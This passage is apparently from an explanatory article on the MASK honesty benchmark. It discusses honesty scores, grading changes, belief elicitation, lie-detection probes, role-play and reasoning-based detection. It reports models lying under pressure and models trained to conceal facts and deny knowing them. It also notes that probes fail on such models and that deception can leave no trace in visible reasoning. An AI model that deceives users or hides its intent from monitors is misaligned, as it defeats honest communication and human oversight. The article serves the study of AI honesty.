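Some developers' models now score much higher. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports identical honesty rates on the public items for that model, Claude Opus 4.5 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and slightly lower rates for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The card shows the rates only in a chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the card, gives readings from the chart of 95.4% for Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The tie between Haiku 4.5 and the far more capable Mythos Preview fits the earlier finding that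 size isn't what makes a model honest. But the public items had been online for a year by then, so models may have seen them in training.

Concordia AI monitors models from 15 developers. In 2025, only four models scored above 80, while 30% scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

xAI's published scores for its Grok models have changed most, but the test has changed too. Grok Code Fast 1 had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% in 2025, above the company's own limit of 50%, as the critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. LLM Stats' *MASK* page lists Grok 4.1 Thinking at 51%. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports rates of 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6, but it uses "MASK-Rectified", a version that doesn't count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing. The card doesn't give scores under the original rule,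 so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the models and how much from the grading.

Even papers that use the original benchmark may measure "honesty" differently. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised the honesty score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to 81.2% by steering its hidden states. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (Góral, Winkels and Basart, 2025) raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 38.0%. The first score seems to count every answer except lies, because it starts close to the 55.1% that Ren and colleagues found for the same model when counting that way. The second seems to count only openly honest answers, for which they found 18.8% with Llama 3.1 8B. If so, some of the gain in the first paper could come from more evasive answers.

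### Is a neutral answer a belief?

The "belief" in MASK is only an answer to another prompt. Ren and colleagues reply that a stable answer across related questions is evidence of something more lasting. For example, a model that holds that Paris is the capital of France should also send a traveller to Paris when asked for directions to the capital. Larger models passed their consistency checks more often, as one would expect if those models' answers were more settled.

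The strength of this evidence depends on the questions. Asking the same question three times is a weak check. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20%, three sampled answers will all agree about 52% of the time, and a fourth could then differ by chance. About 11% of such items would look like lies even if the pressure had no effect. The two indirect questions help more, because a model that is guessing is less likely to stay consistent across different questions.

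Other researchers also filter out facts a model doesn't know, as the flip studies do. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) samples five answers under a neutral assistant prompt and discards the question if the model's answer isn't correct. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that this approach is somewhat circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection.

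A harder objection is that the pressured prompt may change what the model believes, so that its neutral answer no longer shows its belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, accept that consistent answers to rephrased questions usually show what a model believes in a given context. But if the model is keeping up a lie in that context, its answers there are unreliable, and researchers have to extrapolate from a different one. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suggest that Gemini had in effect updated its belief about its identity, in which case its answer was sincere.

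Ren and colleagues tried to avoid such updates by leaving out prompts that cite new evidence. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled honest or lying. That is weaker evidence than it sounds because GPT-4o lied in about 67% of those cases, so it would have matched that many labels by always admitting to a lie. The replies may also show only that the model can recognize a false statement when it reads one.

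### What an internal margin would add

A truth margin would show how firmly a model held its neutral answer. An answer with a probability of 80% has a margin of only 1.4 over its single rival, yet it often passes the test of three agreeing answers, as does an answer with a margin of 8. If the model then gives a false answer under pressure, chance or a small push could easily explain the change from a margin of 1.4. A change from a margin of 8 requires a push of more than 8, so a lucky guess under the neutral prompt is a poor explanation.

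The margin could also separate lying from overclaiming. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. If the model gives the same answer under pressure, MASK will classify the answer as honest, even though its wording overstates the model's confidence.

Under the pressured prompt, though, a margin measures which answer the model is likely to write. A model that is about to lie is likely to write the false answer, so the margin can't reveal intent. Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset that separates an answer's truth from its probability. They gave models a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers, along with examples of questions answered wrongly, which made the false answer to the next question more probable than the true one. Many existing lie-detection probes tracked probability, or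 compliance with instructions, instead of truth.

Cooney and colleagues tested a detector based on the log-probabilities of a model's answers to follow-up questions. The detector worked well when a prompt told models to lie, but performed close to chance on models trained to hide something.

### Role-play and following instructions

An actor who says false things on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows it is a play. Smith and colleagues argue that many MASK replies may be closer to acting than to lying. In one item, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that the documents were safe, which MASK would count as a lie, but it first gave stage directions describing its posture and steady voice.

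The researchers also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see such system prompts in real use. All except Gemma rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher or a machine learning engineer as the likely author. The questions may have made the models more suspicious, so these results don't prove that the models treat the scenarios as fiction while answering.

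One practical test is to tell the model to stop role-playing. After MASK prompts, Gemini almost always gave its real identity when told "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked to describe itself. This suggests that its earlier false answers came from role-play rather than a changed belief. To support the stronger claim of strategic deception, researchers would have to vary what the listener knows and see whether the false statement changes accordingly.

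Sometimes the simplest description of a wrong answer is that the model was following instructions. In one test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, said that a correct answer would help build a weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan. A model that intended to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

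Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie even when the model is playing a conspiracy theorist, because it contradicts what the default assistant would say and the user reads the same falsehood either way. This is reasonable for measuring what users are exposed to. xAI excludes obvious role-play, which makes more sense for judging whether a model tries to deceive, provided the role-play is obvious to the person reading the reply.

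### When the reasoning is visible

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can show whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

A language model that read the reasoning of these 13 models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors based on hidden states or log-probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favours the model that read the reasoning, because the researchers had used the same reasoning to verify that the 13 models held the hidden beliefs. Smith and colleagues add that a model can deceive without writing down its plan, so reasoning with no sign of a lie doesn't show that the answer is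 honest.
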